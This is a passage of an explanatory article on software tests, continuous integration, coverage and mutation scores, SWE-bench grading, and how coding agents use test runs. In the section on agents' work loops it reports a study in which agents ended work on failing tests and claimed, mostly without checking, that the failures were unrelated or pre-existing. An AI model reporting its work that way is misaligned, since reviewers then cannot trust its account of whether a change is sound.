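# Test suites and continuous integration as feedback for coding agents

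## Silent errors, tests and continuous integration

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps inside a repository (a project's files and their change history). Automated tests are short programs that run parts of a project's code and check the results. Programmers have written them for decades to catch their own mistakes. Tests serve the same purpose for a coding agent, and they are one of the few ways it can find out that its change is wrong while it is still working. A continuous integration service runs these tests automatically on every proposed change.

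### Why mistakes in code stay quiet

A driver who drifts out of the lane sees the error within seconds and corrects it.

Some programming mistakes are obvious immediately, such as a missing bracket, which stops a Python program before its first line runs. But a program with a wrong rule can run without crashing and produce output that looks normal. Suppose a billing program should round half units up but rounds some of them down. The invoice still shows a whole number, so the customer has no reason to redo the sum, and the error may continue for months until somebody compares the year's totals with another set of books. Until then it is a latent error, a mistake in the code that has not yet caused a visible failure.

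The delay makes the repair harder, because hundreds of other changes may have gone in since, and any of them could be the cause. Agents also usually stop working on a task after minutes or hours, so a complaint that arrives months later goes to someone else.

### What a test does

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a study of how benchmarks grade coding agents, uses a toy bug report of this sort, in which a function called `round_half` turns 2.5 into 2.0 instead of 3.0. The two checks below come from the paper, but the faulty function above them is just one natural way to get the bug.

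```python
def round_half(x):
    return float(round(x))

def test_round_half():
    assert round_half(2.5) == 3.0
    assert round_half(-2.5) == -3.0
```

Python's built-in `round` rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The bug is easy to overlook because the function handles 2.4, 2.6 and 3.5 correctly and fails only on ties whose whole-number part is even, such as 2.5 or 4.5. If amounts come in tenths and are equally common, one in ten ends in .5 and half of those round the wrong way, so one result in twenty is off by one unit.

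The second function is a test. Each line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. The values 3.0 and -3.0 serve as the oracle, the general term for whatever is used to judge whether a program's output is right. An oracle can also be a written specification, an older version of the program, or a person looking at a screen.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the oracle problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and note that without an automated oracle a human has to do it. Nothing in Python establishes that 3.0 is the right answer here. Rounding ties to even is a respectable convention, and if the firm's contracts prescribe it, the function is right and the test is wrong. Somebody has to know the rule before they can write a test that lets a machine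 check it repeatedly.

Projects keep their tests in a test suite, and much of a suite's value comes later, when someone changes code that already works. Suppose a programmer repairs `round_half` and the test passes, but a year later an agent tidies the file and puts the plain `round` back. This is a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work, and the test fails the next time anyone runs it. *Self Testing Code*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, compares a suite to a bug detector, because programmers who run it several times a day find a bug soon after it is introduced and need to search only the most recent changes. An agent can find a bug within seconds of introducing it. It edits the function, runs the suite, and gets back the name of the failing test and the line that failed, often with the wrong value beside the expected one.

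The suite catches the error only because somebody chose the input 2.5. A suite that tested only 2.4 and 3.5 would pass and leave the error undetected.

Somebody also has to run the test suite, and people and agents can forget to. Continuous integration (CI) runs it automatically. *Continuous Integration* (2024), on the same website, describes a practice in which every programmer merges work into a shared main version at least daily, and an automated build with tests verifies each merge to reveal errors as quickly as possible. The term now also covers the service that builds and tests the code. On a site such as GitHub, a contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that awaits checks and review. The CI service can test the change before a reviewer opens it, though projects differ widely in what they run and how they act on the result.

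### The four outcomes of a test run

A change is either correct or wrong, and the tests either pass or fail.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct change** | Rightly accepted | False alarm |
| **Wrong change** | Miss | Rightly rejected |

The rounding function can produce all four. An agent might replace its body with `math.floor(x + 0.5)`, which adds a half and rounds down. This correctly gives 3 for 2.5 but wrongly gives -2 for -2.5. The test above catches the mistake, but without the second assertion the same change would pass.

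A change that handles both signs correctly passes either version of the test, but it can still fail a stricter one. If the new code returns the integer 3, the assertions hold because 3 equals 3.0 in Python, but a test that compares the printed text with "3.0" fails, even if nothing else in the program prints the value. Correct changes can also fail for reasons outside the code, such as a network timeout during the run.

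The words "miss" and "false alarm" appear in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on Cem Kaner's website. A miss means believing that the program passed although it did something wrong. A false alarm means believing that it failed although it behaved properly. The essay concludes that an oracle is a tool that helps a tester decide and sometimes points to the wrong decision. Two rates follow from the table:

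- miss rate = wrong changes that pass ÷ all wrong changes
- false alarm rate = correct changes that fail ÷ all correct changes

In a hypothetical case, an agent submits 100 changes, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Ten of the wrong ones pass, so the miss rate is 10/40, or 25%. Six of the correct ones fail, so the false alarm rate is 6/60, or 10%. To decide how far to trust a passing result, a reviewer needs a different figure, the share of passing changes that are wrong. Here 64 changes pass and 10 of them are wrong, about 16%. If the same suite, with the same two rates, were used on an agent that got only 10 changes in 100 wrong, that share would drop to about 3%, because there would be fewer wrong changes for the tests to miss.

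Papers on coding agents use different names for these errors. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) call the rejection of a valid solution by tests a "false negative", because they treat a pass as the positive result. Someone who thinks of a test as a bug detector would call the same rejection a false positive.

Both error rates are also hard to measure in practice, because a test run shows only which column of the table a change falls into, not which row. To measure either rate, researchers need a better check on correctness: experienced reviewers, extra tests, or a comparison with the reference patch, which is the change that the project's own developers merged for the same problem. Aggarwal and Hu point out that it is easier to prove that a test is too weak than that it rejects correct patches. One wrong patch that passes is enough to prove a test too weak. A patch that fails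 may be wrong or may have been unfairly rejected, and somebody has to decide which by reading an informally worded description of the task.

### How SWE-bench grades an agent

Much of the evidence on agents and tests comes from the benchmark SWE-bench and its successors. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They ran each one's new tests on the old code, then again after applying the rest of the pull request. A candidate stayed in only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

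For each task the model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in. They check that the reported problem is gone. Every task has at least one, and 40% of tasks have two or more.
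- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They check for regressions, and a task has a median of 51 of them.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a simple case. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed. The fail-to-pass test asserts that the same call returns `2*x/(x-1)`. The test fails on the snapshot, where the call still crashes, and its assertion holds after any fix that works, however the programmer wrote it.

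Many tasks were flawed, so OpenAI and the benchmark's creators screened them. OpenAI worked with 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more from any one of the three removed the task, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed for these or other faults. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from the remainder to make SWE-bench Verified. They are mostly small repairs. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench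 Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks. Deng and colleagues collected 1,865 of them from 41 repositories. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and they hold back the other 858 to check for overfitting. The average reference patch changes 107 lines in about four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. SWE-Bench Pro also adds a list of requirements to each problem statement and, where relevant, an interface that names the classes and functions the tests call. The interface is meant to lower the false alarm rate, since a valid solution could otherwise fail because it gave a function a different name.

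In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks and released a set of 642, of which Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4%. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, so that the miss rate and false alarm rate are both zero. Nobody can check every possible solution, so they checked one correct and one wrong change per task. On the released set, the reference patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. When they rewrote an instruction to fill a gap found by an audit, a second engineer also had to solve the task from the new text alone and pass the hidden tests.

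### Tests the agent can run and tests it cannot

These benchmarks grade an agent with different tests from the ones that help it while it works. OpenAI states that the agent does not see the grading tests. They run after the agent submits its patch, and it does not receive the results as feedback.

An agent can also use the human-written tests already in the repository and tests it writes itself as it works (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*). In that study, the official grading program assigns the label "resolved" or "unresolved".

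Brand and Denain describe the pass-to-pass tests as a selection from the project's own suite, so many of them are probably in the snapshot, where the agent can run them without knowing that they count. On Verified, the selection covers only the test files that the original pull request touched. The fail-to-pass tests, which expose the bug, are hidden from the agent because they were added or changed with the fix, and the snapshot predates it.

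In the rounding example, an agent reads the bug report about 2.5, writes a test for 2.5, switches to `math.floor(x + 0.5)`, sees its test pass and submits. A hidden test with -2.5 fails, and the benchmark records the task as unresolved. In an ordinary project, which has no hidden test, the same patch passes every available test and a reviewer may well merge it, replacing the old error with a new latent one. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests it refers to. Researchers who find wrong patches among the "resolved" tasks of SWE-bench are measuring what the hidden tests miss, but a developer who relies on an agent needs to know what the visible tests miss. The visible tests are likely to be weaker for the bug being fixed. Brand and Denain put bug fixes at 87% of the tasks in Verified, and a bug that a user had to report is usually one that the project's existing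 suite failed to catch.

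## How a bug becomes a failing test

A test can run the exact line that contains a bug and still pass. For it to fail, four things have to happen in the same run:

1. The test runs the faulty code.
2. The fault corrupts the program's state, which means that some stored or returned value differs from what correct code would have produced.
3. The corruption reaches an output.
4. An assertion checks that output.

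Testers call this the RIPR model, after reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. According to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), an older model stopped at propagation. The textbook writers Ammann and Offutt then added revealability, which requires the tester or the oracle to observe the incorrect part of the final state.

### One wrong character

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, but delivery is free for orders of 50 or more. An agent writes "more than 50" instead:

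```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:        # the rule needs >=
        return 0
    return 5

def test_delivery_fee():
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 5
    assert delivery_fee(80) == 0
```

The two assertions run every line and both branches of the `if`, and the test passes. The comparison is false at 20 and true at 80 with either `>` or `>=`, so the faulty line runs twice without producing a wrong state. The two versions differ only at exactly 50, where the function returns 5 and the rule requires 0. Adding `assert delivery_fee(50) == 0` makes the test fail. Orders of exactly 50 are probably not rare, because shoppers add items to reach a threshold like this one.

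Even a test that uses an order of 50 can miss the bug if it calls the function indirectly. Suppose the checkout code calls the function to get the delivery fee, then sets the fee to zero for members. In a checkout test with a member's order of 50, the function returns the wrong fee of 5, but the checkout code replaces it with 0 before calculating the total, so the total is correct. With a non-member's order, the wrong fee appears on the invoice, but the test still passes if it only checks that the invoice lists three items.

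### Multiplying the conditions

The chance that a suite catches a bug is a product of four probabilities, each conditional on the step before it (the bar means "given that"):

P(caught) = P(run) × P(corrupted | run) × P(output wrong | corrupted) × P(checked | output wrong)

This example follows 1,000 bugs using invented but plausible rates. Tests run the faulty code for 60% of the bugs, which leaves 600. Half of those corrupt the program's state in at least one test, which leaves 300. The corruption reaches an output in 80% of these cases, which leaves 240, and an assertion checks the corrupted output in 70% of those. The suite therefore catches 168 of the 1,000 bugs (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168) and misses about 83%.

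None of the four rates looks very low on its own. But if the team wrote enough tests to run every line and the other three rates stayed the same, the suite would still catch only 28% of the bugs. Better inputs that raised the second rate from 0.5 to 1 would bring the total to about 34% without running any more lines. All the steps also have to happen in the same test. The suite misses a bug if one test corrupts the state and only a different test has the right assertion.

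Real test suites miss bugs at each of the later steps. In *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019) planted crude faults by deleting the whole body of a method and, if the method had to return something, leaving a fixed value in its place. They examined 312 of these deletions, in 15 Java projects, where at least one test ran the altered method but no test failed. In 114 cases, the deletion didn't change the program's state. In 115, the state was wrong but the incorrect state disappeared before it reached the test. In the other 83, it reached the test but no assertion checked it.

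Running a faulty method in more tests did not guarantee that one would fail. On average, 20 tests ran each gutted method without failing, and in jsoup, a library for reading web pages, 483 tests ran one of them. A common reason was that the tests called a yes-or-no method only when the answer was yes, so a version that always returned "true" behaved identically. In commons-cli, which reads command-line options, a method that should have recognised a long option returned "false". Its caller accepts long or short options, and the check for short options happened to return "true", so the final answer was still right. Corruption was also more likely to be lost when the faulty method was many calls away from the test.

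The split between the three causes varied a lot by project, and 118 of the 312 cases came from one project. Ordinary bugs are also subtler than a missing method body. Writing `>` instead of `>=` corrupts the state on only one input out of many, so the share of real bugs that tests execute without corrupting the state may well be higher than the 37% found here.

### What coverage and mutation score measure

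Developers can't count the bugs their tests would miss, so they most often measure some form of coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Another method is mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing an operator or a constant, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant, to see whether any of them fail.

Suppose the tool makes four mutants of the delivery function, each with one change. It replaces `>` with `>=` in the first and with `<=` in the second, changes the returned 0 to 1 in the third, and changes the returned 5 to 0 in the fourth. The assertions at 20 and 80 detect every mutant except the one with `>=`.

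| Measure | What it counts | Result for the tests at 20 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Executable lines that at least one test runs | 100% |
| Branch coverage | Outcomes of each decision, true and false, that at least one test takes | 100% |
| Diff coverage | Executable lines added by a change that at least one test runs | 100% |
| Mutation score | Mutants that make at least one test fail | 3 of 4, or 75% |

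Line coverage and diff coverage measure only the first of the four conditions. Branch coverage is somewhat stricter, because a test can cover every line of an `if` without an `else` and never take the false branch. Mutation score depends on all four, but for artificial faults rather than real ones.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, in a loop that counts up from 0 by ones and stops when `index == 10`, changing `==` to `>=` makes no difference. These equivalent mutants should not count against the suite, but no program can identify all of them.

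The undetected mutant in the delivery example is the correct program. A developer who investigates it will see that no test covers an order of exactly 50, and the test they add will depend on where they get the expected value. If they read the shop's rule, they assert a fee of 0, and the test fails and exposes the bug. If they run the function and copy its output, they assert a fee of 5. That test detects the last mutant and raises the mutation score to 100%, but it will fail if anyone later corrects the bug.

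### Code that isn't there

Coverage is the fraction of existing code that the tests run. Suppose the rule also excludes orders to islands from free delivery and the agent forgets to handle them. The function needs another `if`, but a coverage tool can't count the missing line, so it still reports 100%. A mutation tool can't alter that line either. Diff coverage also misses the deletion of a necessary check, because the deletion adds no lines to cover.

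In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a Django task that involved passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password with `str()`. The benchmark's test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches from coding agents passed without the conversion. The test runs the line that sets the password, but it would have needed a password stored as a number to expose the missing call. Nothing in a coverage report would have suggested testing one. Yu and colleagues call this a semantic blind spot, as opposed to a coverage gap, where the tests never run the affected code.

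### Whether the measures predict which bugs tests catch

A test suite can't catch a bug in code it never runs, so very low coverage is bad. It is much less clear whether a suite with 90% coverage is better than one with 70%, and the research on this looks contradictory at first.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program, they randomly drew 1,000 suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from the project's own tests, for a total of 31,000 suites across all five. They then compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it detected. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when coverage and detection rank the suites in the same order and around 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

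When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every project. But a suite with more tests usually covers more code and detects more mutants, so they repeated the comparison among suites of equal size. The correlation dropped in every project. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage. In the date library Joda Time, it fell to about zero.

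They also calculated a second score that counts only the mutants in code the suite runs. These mutants already meet the first condition in the chain, so the score depends only on the other three. Among suites of equal size, this score generally had only a low correlation with coverage, so suites that ran more code were not much better at checking the code they ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

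All of that concerns mutants, which are not real bugs. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the link between mutants and real bugs with 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. They used both developer-written and tool-generated tests. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, independently of coverage.

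Papadakis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018. They drew thousands of random suites for each of 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects, and found that the correlation between mutation score and fault detection almost disappeared when they compared suites of equal size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues re-examined the same faults in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) and argued that much of this drop was a statistical artefact.

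Chen and colleagues argue that because a suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, the correlation between detection and a continuous mutation score can't reach 1. If the score follows a normal distribution, the maximum correlation is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% of them do. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect it. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56 however well the mutation score predicts detection. For many faults, nearly all random suites detect the fault or nearly all miss it, which is enough to keep the correlation close to zero. Chen and colleagues also object that no developer sets out to write a suite of exactly 30 tests.

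To select tests more like people do, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new or, in a separate run, only if it detected a new mutant. Both methods caught more real faults than random suites of the same size. Selecting by coverage worked at least as well as selecting by mutants until there was nothing left to cover, after which selecting by mutants still found useful tests. The best strategy at every size was to select by coverage first and then switch to mutants. When they shrank suites, most of those that still detected all the mutants also still caught the fault, while those that only kept their coverage lost much of their ability to catch it.

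I find this design more convincing because it compares suites of the same size without relying on a correlation coefficient for something it can't do.

 The faults and the tests all come from a handful of Java projects, though, and people wrote those tests.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines this correlation using 318 methods with known bugs from Defects4J. Eleven language models wrote tests for both the buggy and the fixed version of each method, producing 101,123 tests. A bug counted as detected if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

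When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. These correlations rest on only 13 data points, counting two models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Among suites from a single model, both correlations were weak.

When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage barely predicted whether the tests would catch the bug. In one case, the faulty method reported that two pieces of text with identical contents were different because Java stored them as different types. The model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test asserting that they were different. Zhao and colleagues could not use mutation score in this setting because mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the original code, and any test that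 exposes the bug fails on that code. A coding agent that writes tests by reading its own faulty code has much the same problem.

Studies of bugs that appear after release are harder to interpret. *Testability First!* (2019) cites work by Gren and Antinyan that found no correlation between unit test coverage and later defects. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study of 100 Java projects by Kochhar and colleagues, in which projects with a higher ratio of coverage to complexity had fewer bugs after release. Complexity alone could explain that pattern, since it lowers the ratio and probably also causes more bugs.

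### What a passing run proves

A passing run proves that the assertions held for the tested inputs in the environment where the tests ran. Any broader claim is an inference, and statistics can support it only under fairly strict conditions.

Suppose a program fails on some unknown share p of the orders it handles in real use. If somebody draws n orders independently at random from that use and checks each result correctly, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

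(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

A bug with a failure rate below 1% can still affect many customers. If one order in 200 comes to exactly 50, the delivery bug has a failure rate of 0.5%, and a test of 300 random orders would miss it about 22% of the time. A shop with 10,000 orders a day would overcharge on about 50 of them. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

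The bound also assumes that the check detects every failure. If the assertions detect only 70% of wrong outputs, as in the invented figures above, the bound rises to 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n.

A test suite doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody draws its inputs at random from real use. Developers write tests for a new feature or for a bug they have just fixed, and Chen and colleagues point out that most automatic test generators build new tests from earlier ones. So 300 passing tests don't show that the failure rate is below 1%. All 300 could use orders well away from the threshold. Running the same two assertions 150 times doesn't help either, since it still tests only 20 and 80.

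A suite of deliberately chosen tests can also be far more informative than a random sample. Someone who reads "50 or more" and knows that programmers often get boundaries wrong will test 49, 50 and 51, and find the delivery bug with three inputs. Only one random order in 200 triggers the bug, so it would take about 600 random orders to have a 95% chance of finding it.

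## How agents use test results while they work

A coding agent issues one command at a time and reads the result before it picks the next. To fix a bug, it usually inspects the code, reproduces the bug, edits, runs tests, reads the output, and then revises or stops.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a customer complains that the shop with the free-delivery threshold charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50. The agent searches the repository for "delivery" and reads `delivery_fee` and the code that calls it. It hasn't run any code yet, so its idea of the cause is only a guess. It then runs a one-line script that prints `delivery_fee(50)`. The output is 5, which reproduces the bug and shows that the fault is in this function. An output of 0 would have suggested that the fault was in the checkout code instead.

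The agent changes `>` to `>=`, reruns the script and gets 0. Then it runs the test suite to see whether the edit broke anything else. The end of the output might look like this:

```
FAILED tests/test_invoice.py::test_total_at_50 - assert 50 == 55
FAILED tests/test_export.py::test_pdf - ModuleNotFoundError
2 failed, 139 passed in 41.30s
```

The invoice test fails because somebody wrote it by copying the program's old output, so it expects the wrong total of 55. The export test fails because it needs a library that this machine lacks. Neither failure comes from a mistake in the edit. An agent that blames its own edit for every failure might undo a correct fix to satisfy the invoice test, but if it ignores every failure, it will eventually miss a real bug.

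The agent can quickly check whether its edit caused the failures by running the failing tests on the code from before the edit. The export test fails on the old code too, so the edit didn't cause that failure. The invoice test passes on the old code, so the edit did change its result, and the agent needs to know the shop's rule to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

Agents seldom check whether a failing test also failed before they changed the code. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents using recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra built 73 software features in successive stages. In 367 stages, the agent stopped although its last test run had failed. In 321 of those, it said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it, but it had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321. The explanation may often have been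 correct, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing run still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

Test results give an agent no reason to revise its code when every test it can see passes. In one setting of *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 of a model's first programs passed every visible test. The model revised none of them, and five failed hidden tests.

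Test results also go out of date. A test that passed at step 40 may no longer pass if, at step 60, the agent edited the function it covers. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long record of commands and outputs does not mark which results are still current. Agents therefore act on old file contents or repeat work whose results still hold.

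The loop of testing and correcting code took shape in 2023. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) fed the results of unit tests (tests of one small piece of code) back to a model so that it could correct its program. Reflexion, published by Shinn and colleagues the same year, had the model write a comment on why an attempt failed and use it in the next attempt. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) later distinguished feedback after a run, such as an error message, from feedback on the program's intermediate states. A coding agent can get both by adding a print statement inside a function and running it again.

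### How often agents run tests

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,745 traces, or complete logs of an agent's work, from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, covering four agents and twelve language models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, with every combination of agent, model and benchmark weighted equally. GPT-5.2 in a minimal agent ran them twice per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the open-source agent OpenHands ran them almost 19 times.

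About 58% of the runs passed. In every combination, runs in the last third of a task passed more often than runs in the first third. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, for example, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write better-targeted tests as they come to understand the problem. But a test that reproduces a bug is supposed to fail until the agent fixes it, so the pass rate should rise even if the agent's testing doesn't improve.

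### Taking execution away

To find out whether all these runs help, Lin and colleagues compared agents that could run code with agents that couldn't. They took the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. Three agents attempted each issue at five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Two of the agents were commercial, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The third was the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. The five levels were:

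- **Prohibited:** the prompt forbids tests and project scripts, and the machine lacks the libraries the project needs.
- **Quota of one point:** a run of the test framework costs one point and a Python script costs 0.3.
- **Quota of three points:** the same prices apply.
- **Budget-guided:** the agent may run anything, but the prompt asks it to consider the cost.
- **Unrestricted:** the prompt sets no limit.

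The table compares the two extremes.

| Agent and benchmark | Solved, prohibited | Solved, unrestricted | Tokens saved by the ban | Time saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% | 67% |

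The ban on execution lowered the two commercial agents' average solve rate by 1.25 percentage points. Each agent attempted the same issues with and without execution, for a total of 400 pairs of attempts. Only pairs with different outcomes affect the comparison. The agent solved the issue only with execution in 21 pairs and only without it in 16, and that difference of 5 in 400 is the 1.25 points. A fair coin tossed 37 times would give a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result is far from statistically significant.

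That doesn't prove that running code makes no difference. If the 400 pairs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 points in favour of the ban to 4.2 points in favour of running code. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points, and could establish this only for Codex on Verified.

The ban also depended partly on Claude Code following instructions. It still attempted about 0.8 test runs per issue, and about 0.4 per issue returned a usable pass or fail, compared with about five when it was free to run tests. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified attempts with the test commands blocked in the tool itself. Claude Code solved 63 issues with the commands blocked and 67 without restrictions. That four-point difference is within the noise for 100 issues, but it is larger than the headline figure. Even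 with the commands blocked, the agent could read the project's tests and work out what they would do.

The quota results are harder to interpret. Codex solved fewer Lite issues with a quota of one point (68%) than with no execution at all (74%). OpenCode did best with that quota, solving 14% on Lite and 17% on Verified. Lin and colleagues think a cap helps a weak model because test output otherwise fills its limited context, the amount of text it can take in at once. But the quota was just an instruction in the prompt, and only Codex came close to following it, with about 1.2 test runs per issue. Claude Code attempted about six, and OpenCode attempted about 13 on Lite, more than it did with no quota, so running fewer tests can't explain OpenCode's better score there.

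### What the runs cost

Models read and write text in tokens, short fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token. On Verified, Claude Code used about 167,000 tokens and 21 minutes per issue when it could run code, and 63,000 tokens and under 10 minutes when it couldn't.

Test output is expensive partly because the model processes it more than once. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that every call to the model includes the conversation so far. A 2,000-token test log added after call 10 of a 40-call task goes through the model 30 times, for a total of 60,000 tokens. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but the model still processes it.

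Claude Code also took 2.1 times as many turns and made 2.8 times as many edits when it could execute code as when it was banned from doing so. Codex ran tests only about three times per issue and used more than 400,000 tokens whether or not it could run them, so the ban did little to reduce its token use.

Running a project's tests also requires somebody to maintain an environment with the right language version and libraries, often a separate one for each release. The ban on running tests removes this work, and a company that uses agents on hundreds of repositories might care more about that than about saving tokens.

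More testing doesn't reliably lead agents to solve more issues. In a study of agent-written tests, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files. No model's solved rate changed significantly, but three of the six models used substantially different numbers of calls or tokens.

### Why the ban cost so little

This is partly because the agents rarely needed a test run to find the bug. Among the issues that Claude Code solved under both conditions, it edited at least one of the right files about 98% of the time in each condition. It ran code to reproduce the bug in 55% of these issues, but only about half of those runs returned anything that helped locate it, such as a file name or line number. Many of the other runs failed because of environment problems or returned only a generic message.

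Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts contained only one edit, with or without execution. A test run can do no more than confirm a correct edit, and it helps fix a wrong one only if the test fails and the agent can work out why.

Lin and colleagues looked at the checks each agent ran after its first edit on issues it failed both with and without execution. Among the cases with any such check, at least one check passed in 81% for Claude Code, 100% for Codex and only 11% for OpenCode. OpenCode ran no check at all in nearly half of its failures. Its weaker model mostly failed to produce code and tests that passed together, so it seldom got a passing result that could mislead it, but its tests weren't necessarily better at exposing errors.

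These percentages are approximate. They are based on 84 failures for Claude Code and 55 for Codex, but the paper's table of outcomes lists 58 and 48. The criterion is also loose, because any passing run after the first edit meets it, even if a later run failed or the test had little to do with the bug.

More importantly, the 81% to 100% figure covers only final failures, so it isn't the miss rate of the agents' tests. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong edits. Its tests catch 60, which it repairs, and the other 40 pass its tests but fail the official ones. All the final failures passed the agent's own tests, even though those tests caught 60% of the errors. The figure is still good evidence that a passing check shouldn't reassure a reviewer much about the failures that remain.

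The comparison with the ban is better evidence on that point because it includes the repaired errors. If test runs had helped agents fix many patches that would otherwise have been wrong, the solved rate should have dropped noticeably without them. But agents that couldn't run code may have read it more carefully and caught some of the same errors.

For small fixes to well-known Python projects, then, test runs probably add a few points at most for agents like these. I wouldn't extend the result much further, because the issues and their fixes are public and the models may have seen some of them in training. Lin and colleagues argue that OpenCode's model guards against this because its training data ends before SWE-bench Verified came out. But Verified consists of older SWE-bench tasks, so that model could have seen the original fixes too. It also solved so few issues that banning test runs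 could not have lowered its score much.

They also claim to refute the idea that execution helps more with complex bugs, but their sample of 13 issues is far too small to do so. These were the Verified issues whose reference patch changed four or more separate places. Claude Code solved six of them (46%) with execution banned and three (23%) with it allowed.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Feedback should matter more on long tasks than on one-line fixes, because an early mistake in a long task can affect everything the agent builds on it. The limited evidence suggests that it does.

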